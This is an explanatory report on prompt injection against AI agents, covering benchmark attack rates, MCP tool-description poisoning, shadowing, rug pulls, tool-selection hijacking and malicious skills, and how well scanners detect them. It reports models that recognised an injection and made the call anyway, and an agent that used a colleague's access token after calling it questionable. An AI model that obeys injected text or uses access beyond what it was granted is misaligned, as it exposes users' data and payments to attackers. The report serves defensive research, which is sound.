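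The newest models appear in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026. PromptArmor took professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had discovered. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5. The two highest rates were 72.9% for Beam and 91.4% for Grok 4.5. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, isn't on the leaderboard.

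PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable, and it advertises that its attacks beat those of other benchmarks. The margins of error are also wide. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 2.4% plus or minus 2.2 points, so its lead over Gemini 4 Argon could be chance, although its lead over Fable 5.2 probably isn't. Still, the results broadly match what developers report about their own progress. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which PromptArmor measured a rate of 33.3%.

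### Why the same model gets different scores

The published rates for Opus 5 range from zero to 10%. All of Anthropic's results in the table are for the model with extended thinking, where it writes out its reasoning before acting.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Source of the attacks | Attack success | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | Fixed set taken from a competition | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
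| Coding, 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained against earlier models, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, at least one success in 13 scenarios | Anthropic |
| Graphical interface, 14 scenarios | Automated attacker tuned to the test cases, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, all in one scenario | Anthropic |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | Professional attackers, ten attempts per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 scenarios | Anthropic |
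| The same browser scenarios with auto mode | The same attacks | None | Anthropic |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks derived from PromptArmor's research, k=5 (normally five attempts per case) | 10.0% | PromptArmor |

Part of the variation comes from the setting. In the public competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that call tools, 3.1% on those that use a graphical interface and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real sessions, may have looked more like the models' safety training. A model can also resist attacks well in one setting and poorly in another. In Anthropic's comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 came second to Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, but in the browser tests without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. Claude Sonnet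 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark but had the best browser results of the four Claude models Anthropic compared.

Extended thinking doesn't have a consistent effect on vulnerability. It made Opus 4.8 less vulnerable in coding, where attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time with thinking and 17.4% without, but more vulnerable in the browser, where they succeeded 31.5% of the time with thinking and 17.8% without. A company therefore can't assume that a good score in one setting will carry over to its own agent.

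The choice of attacks matters at least as much. In Gray Swan's competition, 0.5% of all attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, a rate that includes many failed experiments by participants. When the researchers reran attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 2.5% succeeded. On another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of what it calls very strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

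Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks can make it look much safer than it is, because developers may have trained it on similar attacks and a real attacker can try another attack when one fails. Anthropic warns of this in the Opus 5 system card, and Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. The coding and graphical interface tests in the table use attackers that learn from their failures, although the coding attacker learned on earlier models rather than on Opus 5.

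Beam's attack success rates were 3.1% and 3.6% in Reflection's tests, which used one fixed message and one attempt per run, but 72.9% in PromptArmor's. Repetition alone can't explain the gap, because five independent attempts at 3.1% each would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time. Kimi K3's rates were 0.0% and 0.2% in Reflection's tests and 31.4% in PromptArmor's. The tasks and harnesses also differed, so the attacks may not account for the whole gap. Reflection cautions that a score of 0% means only that nobody saw a success in those runs.

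A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's weakness. The fixed attack succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra only 1.2% of the time on one of Reflection's task sets, but the model completed just 61% of the ordinary tasks there and 22% on the other set. Some attacks may have failed only because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions.

Comparing companies is harder still because they don't publish the same tests. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection results for four settings and OpenAI for one, while Google published none for its Gemini models. Outside benchmarks help, but Gray Swan works with the developers whose models it tests, and PromptArmor sells protection against the attacks it measures.

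### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If each attempt against Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − (0.998)^15, or about 3.0%. The measured figure is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 27 of the 28 scenarios were safe and that each attack on the remaining one had a 5.6% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt would still be 0.2%. But 15 attempts would succeed about 58% of the time in the weak scenario and never in the others, for an overall rate of about 2.1%. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but any variation between scenarios pushes the result below 3.0%.

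The effect is larger for Opus 4.5. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% within ten attempts and over 99% within 100. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%, which means that all 100 strong attacks failed in more than a third of cases.

A company cannot tell its own risk from the average attack success rate. Its agent may be safer than the average suggests if it resembles one of the resistant scenarios, but the risk is much higher if it resembles a weak one. In Anthropic's coding test, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker got through at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. Scanning tool results for injected instructions reduced that number to four.

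Real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at the same agent. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice them. But if the company uses a widely sold product, attackers could practise on their own copy.

### Thousands of documents

A small success rate matters more when an agent reads many documents. If the invoice agent read 2,000 documents a month and one in every thousand contained an attack, it would encounter 24 attacks a year. If each attack had a 0.2% chance of success, the company would have about a 5% chance of at least one successful attack that year. Across 10,000 companies running similar agents, the expected total would be about 480 successful attacks a year.

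Those attacks probably wouldn't be spread evenly over time. Many companies use the same model, and an attacker can send the same email to all of them or put the same text on a public web page. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack that succeeds once may therefore succeed at many companies within days, before the developer changes the model or its safeguards. An average of 480 a year could mean several months with few cases, then hundreds at once. A software vulnerability can also affect many companies at once, but a patch closes it, whereas retraining a model against one attack may leave it open to a reworded version.

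The assumed share of documents that contain attacks, one in a thousand, is the least certain number in this calculation. The benchmarks measure how often attacks succeed once an agent has read them, not how often attackers try. David C writes that such attacks are "regularly reported" and that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, but neither statement gives a rate.

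User reports would probably undercount successful attacks. In the competition, the agent's reply after a successful attack generally gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. The harmful action might appear in the agent's record of tool calls, but these records can be long and complicated, and few users are likely to read them after a task that seems to have gone well.

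## Tool descriptions and other metadata as an attack point

An email can influence the invoice agent only after the agent opens it. The currency converter's description is in the context before the agent takes its first step and normally stays there for the whole task.

For a conventional program, such a description would only be documentation. A programmer who wanted to convert kroner to euros would read the currency firm's manual, write code that calls its service, and test the result. The finished program never reads the manual, so it would go on converting kroner as before even if the firm later rewrote the manual as nonsense.

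An agent reads a tool's description every time it works, and it can't check that description against the tool's code. Suppose a currency converter is described as returning today's exchange rate, but its code returns last month's. An agent using it to fill in a ledger would probably enter the wrong amount, even though there was no attack.

### From a server's list to a tool call

The harness collects tool definitions from every MCP server it connects to. Each definition has a main description, and each parameter can have its own. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) write in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the main description is free text of any length. They read the code of eleven frameworks and found that all of them copy this text into the context without checking it.

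The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool and the parameter definitions to fill in the tool's arguments. If the currency converter had a field for the supplier's name, the model would probably fill that in along with the amount and the currencies, and the currency firm would receive information it didn't need.

A description can also change how the agent uses other tools. All the descriptions share one context, and nothing limits the currency firm's text to currency, so it could include a rule about sending email or scheduling payments. If the model followed that rule, it would call the mail or accounting service with altered arguments, and the currency server might receive no request. The record of tool calls would then show only services that the company trusts.

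The bookkeeper would have little chance of noticing, because many applications show the user a tool's name or a short summary, while the model receives the full text.

### Hidden instructions

"Tool poisoning" means placing malicious instructions in a tool's description. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that makes security tools for agents. The company classes the attack as a form of indirect prompt injection.

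Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on Cursor, a popular coding agent. In the first experiment, the researchers connected it to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read private files and pass their contents to the tool through an extra parameter. The agent did so, and the server received the user's login keys. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the keys.

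The second experiment used two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one that again offered to add numbers. The malicious tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given. The agent never needed to call the malicious tool. Invariant Labs named this technique shadowing.

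These experiments showed that the attack could work, but not how often. Four months later, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured its success rate in *MCPTox*, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 test cases, they added one poisoned tool to a server's genuine ones, gave the agent an ordinary request, and recorded its tool calls. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to use a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action.

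Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Models rarely detected the attack, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, refused in less than 3% of cases. The most effective attacks altered the arguments of a call the user wanted anyway, such as the recipient of an email. These succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for attacks that used a false rule to trigger an extra, unrelated action. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to detect because the call itself still matches the request.

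The average probably understates how often the text influenced the agent. In 18.9% of the failed attacks the researchers analysed, the agent called the poisoned tool itself, which they counted as a failure because a user could notice it more easily. On the other hand, *MCPTox* recorded what agents tried to do and didn't check whether the actions would have worked. The servers were real, but the researchers wrote the poisoned descriptions with help from language models, so the results don't show how many public servers contain such text.

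*MCPTox* also shows that resistance to injected emails and resistance to poisoned descriptions are separate. The researchers put attacks from an older benchmark, written for tool results, into tool descriptions, where the attacks almost never worked. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, they succeeded 0.1% of the time, while attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time. One likely reason is that a tool result is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many earlier in the context. A company therefore can't use a model's score on injected emails or web pages to judge how the model will handle a malicious tool description.

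### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in *MCPTox* are now old. Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested 18 models in July 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran each model through eleven frameworks and, for comparison, directly through OpenAI's programming interface. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for handling files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned metadata. The researchers planted a secret in one of the files and set up a web server to simulate the attacker's.

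With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 produced a usable result. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of these, or 22.9%. The success rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 44.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 14.5%, so Anthropic's models have improved a great deal. Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Wang and colleagues had found that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they were better at following instructions. The newer results don't support that as a general rule, and they fit better with the finding from Gray Swan's competition that resistance depends mostly on how developers train a model.

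The 22.9% covers outcomes of very different severity. In 255 cases, or 2.8% of the usable results, the secret reached the researchers' web server. In another 487, the agent contacted that server without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the web server. In 1,067 of these, that was only because the agent had called a tool on the malicious server, which was a dummy that recorded the call but made no web requests. The share of attacks that would have caused real harm therefore lies between 2.8% and 22.9%.

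Models sometimes carried out an attack even after recognising it. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the tool call anyway. Similarly, the agent that used a colleague's access token did so after calling this "ethically questionable".

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the full set of tests twice, and 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result both times. The overall success rate hardly changed, so at most about 15% of the attacks that succeeded in one run can have failed in the other. This is better evidence on reproducibility than the bug studies offer, and it suggests that agent failures can recur quite reliably if the input stays the same, though it seldom does in ordinary use.

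The choice of framework made much less difference than the choice of model. Nine of the twelve configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, mainly because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios before the model read anything. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls. SmolAgents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, which may make the model's safety training less effective.

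All the attacks were static and based on published techniques, so some models' training data may have included similar ones. An attacker who adapted to a particular model would probably succeed more often. The tests also didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Winning selection over rival tools

A tool's provider can influence an agent without hiding anything. If the invoice agent had two currency converters, it might use the one with the more persuasive description for most conversions.

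In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tool's description affects whether a model uses it. They gave models a request and two tools that were identical except for the last digit of their names and an edit to one tool's description. The most effective single edit added a sentence claiming that the tool was the best for the job and that the model should use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11 to 1. Even a claim that the developers actively maintained the tool made GPT-4.1 use it about four times as often.

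The order of the tools mattered too. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The researchers tested each pair in both orders so that position couldn't explain the effect of the wording.

The two tools in this experiment did the same job, so choosing one over the other did no harm. In practice, the better advertised tool could be slower, more expensive or malicious. Banning promotional wording would be hard, because good documentation also makes a model more likely to choose a tool. For example, adding a usage example, which MCP's guidance recommends, increased the tool's use.

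*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack that deliberately exploits this kind of influence. ToolHijacker targets agents with access to far more tools than fit comfortably in the context. In these agents, a program called a retriever first converts the request and every tool description into lists of numbers, then picks the descriptions whose numbers are most similar to the request's. The model then chooses from this shortlist, which contained five tools in the main tests.

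A malicious description therefore has to get its tool selected first by the retriever and then by the model. The simulated attacker couldn't see the target's model, retriever or other tools, and developed the description on a stand-in system. The researchers added one malicious tool to a library of 199 and to another of 9,650, and tested seven tasks in each, with 100 wordings per task. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time in the small library and 85.1% in the large one. Without the attack, it chose a suitable tool in at least 98% of cases. Across all eight models, the attack's success rates ranged from 70% to 100%.

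Existing defences did little to stop the attack. StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that train a model to ignore injected instructions, failed, and one version of the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against StruQ. A filter that looks for unnatural wording missed 86% of the malicious descriptions from that version. Those descriptions were also about as long as ordinary ones, so checking their length wouldn't have identified them.

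The ToolHijacker attack counted as successful once the agent selected the malicious tool, and the researchers didn't test what the tool could do afterwards. Both experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier. Recent Claude models had low rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but those tests measured harmful actions, so they don't show that this problem has gone away. A model can learn to refuse an instruction to steal a file, but there is nothing obvious to refuse in an exaggerated claim about a currency converter.

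### Descriptions that change after approval

The bookkeeper's company might read every tool description before it connects a server, but that review covers only the text the server supplied that day. Invariant Labs used the term "rug pull" for an attack in which a server is approved with a harmless description and later replaces it with a malicious one. Invariant Labs compared this to attacks on public code libraries, where someone publishes a harmless package and adds malicious code in a later version.

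A client could warn users whenever a tool's description differs from the one they approved, but honest providers also change their descriptions often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample since their first version and withdrawn another 22.1%. Most warnings would be about routine updates, and users might soon approve the updates without reading the warnings.

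In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry as of August 2026. The registry is a public directory that keeps a short description of each server and details of where to find it, but no tool definitions. A provider can therefore rewrite those definitions, which the model reads, without leaving any trace in the registry.

Even the information the registry does keep often changes. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses. In 370 cases, the server's address had moved to a different host while its name stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

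The registry looks more stable over short periods. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that only 3.3% of servers changed their registry description within 30 days. This figure includes servers that never published a second version. Registry descriptions are also summaries of at most 100 characters, so the figure can't show how often the much longer descriptions of individual tools change.

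### Looking for poisoned descriptions on public servers

Kraishan also searched for tool poisoning itself, using a scanner that checked the source code of 14,353 servers for suspicious patterns, such as instructions to hide an action from the user. The scanner found no poisoned descriptions. If it could detect every case, the true share of servers with poisoned descriptions would be below 0.027%, at the 95% confidence level.

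That limit is probably too low. The scanner could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories behind those servers, and the same calculation for those 4,238 alone gives about 0.09%. A scanner of this type can also miss disguised instructions. When Shaikh and Montaruli built one, it caught only 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, partly because some placed the malicious text outside the description. The search also left out servers without public code, and a remote server can supply text that differs from its public code.

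Automated scanners also raise false alarms. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine referred the agent to another tool on the same server, as good documentation often does. If the same rate applied to the 69,027 tool definitions that Kraishan extracted, the scanner would raise nearly 5,000 false alarms.

On this evidence, obvious tool poisoning seems rare on public servers, but nobody has a good estimate of how common disguised versions are. Attackers may have had little reason to use the registry so far, since half of the servers in Kraishan's census had at most one GitHub star, a rough measure of popularity.

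Other metadata can't yet make up for an unreliable description. MCP lets developers add annotations to a tool, for example to mark it as read-only. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 400 servers and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked these optional safety annotations. Annotations can also carry attacks, which succeeded 24.3% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, about as often as attacks overall.

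### Who should check the text

Before publishing their results, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations whose software passes tool definitions to agents. The organisations rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on information exactly as it arrives. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the host application should protect against changed descriptions by reviewing tool calls. Microsoft, responding to a report about AutoGen, pointed out that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, also expected users to vet their servers, but promised to explain the risk more clearly.

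The argument from trust is reasonable for a local server. Anyone who installs one already lets its code run on their machine, and malicious code could steal files without using a tool description. The argument is weaker for a remote server. The currency firm's code runs on the firm's own computers and cannot access the company's mailbox or ledger, but the firm can use the description to influence an agent that can. This makes the agent a confused deputy. A company may reasonably trust the firm to convert currencies without trusting it to direct payments.

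### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft takes a stricter view of tool descriptions in its taxonomy of agent failures. The first version, published in April 2025, was based on attacks by its red team (staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses), reviews by other teams and interviews with outside developers. It separated security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures that harm users or society.

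The first version also separated "novel" failures from "existing" ones. Novel failures were unique to agents, and nobody had observed them in other generative AI systems. They included an attacker taking over or impersonating an agent, or changing the flow of work between several agents. Existing failures, such as bias and false statements, also occur in other AI systems but can become more likely or more harmful in agents. Microsoft classed prompt injection through outside content, poisoned memory and ways around human approval as existing failures.

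In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories.

| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a tool definition, brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task lead the agent to pursue a different goal |
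| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and the agent in charge doesn't check |
| Computer use agent visual attack | An agent that works from screenshots follows instructions that a person wouldn't notice on the screen |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session distorts later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious |
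| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker poisons a tool description or uses one server to override another |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan |

The categories overlap. A malicious tool description could count as both a supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, and also as goal hijacking if it redirects the task.

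In a conventional supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into a component that other people install. Microsoft argues that a compromised tool definition instead changes the agent's behaviour through its instructions, "without touching any binary" (compiled program). Microsoft classes this attack as novel because it became possible only when agents began reading tool definitions from outside providers.

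If the server is remote, no program on the user's machine changes. A local server's descriptions are usually part of its source code, so poisoning one changes a file, which a check for altered files could detect. A scanner that looks only for dangerous operations would still find nothing wrong, because the code that converts currencies hasn't changed. Microsoft therefore advises companies to include tool descriptions in their inventory of software components and to "treat natural-language tool descriptions as code". This advice is hard to reconcile with the company's reply about AutoGen, unless it expects the companies that use the framework to do all the checking.

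Outsiders can't check most of the evidence for the new version. Microsoft bases it on 12 months of red-team tests but doesn't name the systems or report how many it tested. It says testers got around human approval at "very high frequency" and used prompt injection and poisoned memory at "high frequency", but it gives no numbers. This ranking could reflect which attacks the testers tried most often. Microsoft also says the tests disproved some of its earlier predictions, but it doesn't say which ones.

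The case for including tool poisoning doesn't depend on those tests, since Invariant Labs, Wang and colleagues, and Shaikh and Montaruli all demonstrated it independently. Microsoft goes further and says tool poisoning has moved from a theoretical risk to a "live attack surface", but describes no case of a poisoned tool description harming a user.

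## Skills and the limits of code scanning

An attacker can fit more into a skill than into a poisoned tool description. The Danish VAT skill could run to several pages and include scripts. Companies already use scanners to look for malicious code in downloaded software, and security firms now offer versions for skills. The better ones catch most skills that deliver ordinary malware. They have more trouble when the harm depends on the skill's instructions to the agent, and they can't check changes that the skill's author makes after the scan to a web page the skill refers to.

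### What a scanner examines

The simplest scanners look for known malware. They search a file for text or code that appeared in earlier attacks, or they calculate its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with a list of known malware hashes. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, has a plug-in for agents. The plug-in automatically uploads compiled programs for analysis but never scripts or text files, and it can block only files whose exact hashes the service has already flagged (VirusTotal, 2026). This keeps users' private documents off the service, but a new malicious skill made of text and scripts would normally pass.

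Static analysis examines code without running it. It looks for dangerous operations, such as starting another program or sending data over the network, and for outside packages with a bad record. Dynamic analysis runs the code in a sandbox and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts.

Skills are difficult for all of these methods. Installing a package, reading an access key and contacting an outside service would be suspicious in a calculator, but they are normal steps in many skills. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran YARA, a widely used tool for matching known patterns, on 140 skills. It raised an average of 106 alerts on harmless skills and 60 on malicious ones.

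Workloft, a small firm, had the same problem with NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector, which it used without the optional language model. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, report that it raised 276 serious alerts on 107 skills, plug-ins and sets of configuration files. They read every alert and found nothing malicious. Some alerts were for skills that quote a common injection phrase when telling the agent to ignore it. The scanner did block nine of the ten malicious skills that the firm planted as a test. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, describes an earlier trial at the same firm, in which almost all of the 15 flagged skills were official plug-ins.

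Skills are also harder to test in a sandbox than programs are. The instructions do nothing until a model follows them, so the tester has to put an agent in the sandbox, and the agent may take different steps each time. The harmful step may depend on a request the tester never makes. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore warn that one clean run doesn't show that a skill is harmless.

### Harm outside the code

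A skill can do harm even if it contains no code. Suppose the VAT skill included an instruction to email a copy of every invoice to an outside address for auditing. A search for dangerous code would find nothing, and the invoice agent already has permission to send email. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to ask why a guide to VAT codes includes an instruction to send invoices anywhere.

The harm may also be apparent only to someone who reads the instructions and a script together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions require the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script uploads the finished file to an outside server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate skills need similar uploads. Two scanners with fixed rules passed the skill, and three that use language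 models either missed it or gave different answers depending on the model. The server's address includes the name of a published research attack, so the skill may have been a test rather than a real attack.

Agents can't be relied on to notice such problems themselves. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had language models turn 471 harmful commands into 2,826 harmless-looking skills, then gave these to two coding agents. Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 2% of the 5,629 runs. Other agents may do much better, since resistance to poisoned tool descriptions also varied greatly between models.

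Other instruction files carry the same risk. AGENTS.md is a text file that contains instructions for coding agents working on a project, and many agents read it automatically when they start. A developer who copies a project from the internet may load a stranger's instructions without installing any skill. Some websites publish a similar file for language models, called llms.txt. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that such files on 120 domains contained unclaimed references that an attacker could register.

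ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns that if a malicious skill writes instructions to the file where an agent keeps its long-term notes, those instructions may remain after the user deletes the skill.

### Malicious skills in the wild

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The most detailed study of such skills so far is *MalSkillBench* (June 2026), for which Guo, Jia and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. They started from public reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from old versions of the marketplace's files. Two researchers checked each skill.

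Most of the 703 skills (607, or 86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. The skill offers to do something useful but first tells the user or the agent to install another program, which is malicious. Most of these attacks therefore end with someone running malware, much as attacks through malicious software packages do. Two accounts had published 569 of the skills, and 247 targeted cryptocurrency.

Only 12 skills, or 1.7%, targeted the agent itself, for example by changing its goals or how it prioritises instructions. One added a command that would run at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) also describes skills that change an agent's future behaviour.

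The true share of such skills could be higher. Guo and colleagues started from known attacks and then searched the same accounts, which favours large campaigns. An attack that consists of a few sentences is also harder to notice than one that installs malware.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this bias by scanning all 66,157 skills in a copy of ClawHub from April 2026. Their scanner flagged 2,473, and after test runs and manual review they confirmed 627 as malicious, just under 1% of all the skills. Two publishers accounted for 552 of them. By mid-July, only 23 of the 627 were still in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious. However, nobody reviewed the 63,684 skills that the scanner had passed.

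Manual review can also miss malicious instructions, because some skills hide them from reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) follows up on the company's October 2026 analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. Submitted skills aren't a random sample, so the study can't show how common skills with hidden instructions are on marketplaces, but reviewers can't assume that the visible text is all the agent will read. When Guo and colleagues generated malicious skills for testing, however, those with hidden instructions worked 62.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% for those with malicious code.

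### How well scanners detect malicious skills

To test scanners on more than the few attack types common in the wild, Guo and colleagues added 3,214 generated skills. An agent ran each one in a sandbox, and the researchers kept those that showed the intended behaviour. They also included 27 samples from the scanners' own test files and 4,000 popular ClawHub skills, which they treated as harmless. The table gives results for five of the 12 scanner configurations they tested.

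| Scanner | Method | Share of all 3,944 malicious skills detected | Share of the 703 wild skills detected | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | At least 92%* | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 (15.5%) |
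| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 (0.1%) |

*Calculated from the detection rates for the four most common types of attack.

VirusTotal did well on wild skills because most of them deliver malware. It caught 99.3% of those, but only 9.1% of the 33 that steal passwords and other credentials. A test on wild skills alone would greatly overstate VirusTotal's usefulness against other kinds of attack.

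VirusTotal's four false alarms may also overstate its precision. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's security checks, and ThreatDown reports that OpenClaw works with VirusTotal on security. If those checks had removed the skills that VirusTotal flags, few such skills would have been left to cause false alarms.

The scanners that use language models found many more kinds of attack, although most did worse on malicious instructions than on malicious code. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of skills with malicious code and 74.8% of those with malicious instructions. Cisco's scanner, without its language model, detected 46.9% and 18.7%. Sentry's scanner detected 97.6% of skills with malicious instructions in the detailed results of *MalSkillBench*, although the paper's summary says that the best scanner also "collapses" on such attacks. Some of the malicious instructions may have been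 fairly easy to spot, since the researchers also kept skills whose instructions the test agent had recognised and refused.

Guo and colleagues found that combining a software package scanner with a prompt injection filter doesn't work well either. When an alert from either tool was enough to reject a skill, the combinations that caught nearly all malicious skills also rejected most of the harmless ones. When both tools had to agree, the combinations with the fewest false alarms caught at most 5% of malicious skills. The scanner examines the code and the filter examines the text, but neither checks whether the code and text fit the skill's stated purpose.

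### Analysing instructions and code together

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues presented SCS, a scanner that tries to make this check. It first divides a skill's instructions into steps. A language model then translates each step that matters for security into simple program statements, using a fixed list of operations such as reading a file, sending data or installing a package. Ordinary software checks the statements and returns malformed ones to the model for correction. SCS then combines the statements with an analysis of the skill's scripts in a single graph, which shows how data moves between the instructions and the scripts.

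For each value in the graph, SCS records a trust level *t* from 0 (trusted) to 3 (untrusted), a sensitivity level *s* from 0 (public) to 4 (secret), and a set *C* of the operations that produced it. When two values combine, the result takes the higher number on each scale and all the operations from both:

(t₁, s₁, C₁) ⊔ (t₂, s₂, C₂) = (max(t₁, t₂), max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

If a script merges a secret file with text from an untrusted website, for example, the result is both secret and untrusted. Fixed rules then flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching an operation that sends data over the network. In the PowerPoint skill, SCS could trace the presentation from the editing instructions through the backup script to the outside server.

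Zhao and colleagues tested SCS on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, using five different language models for the translation. On average, it detected 95.2% of the malicious skills, and 80.2% of its alerts were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones.

With a strong model, SCS performs about as well as AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner that asks the model for a verdict. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, SCS detected 89.7% of malicious skills and AI-Infra-Guard detected 90.6%, with similar numbers of false alarms. The main advantage of SCS is that it depends less on the model. With GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate fell to 61.5%, while SCS detected 95.7%. SCS also used about a quarter as many tokens.

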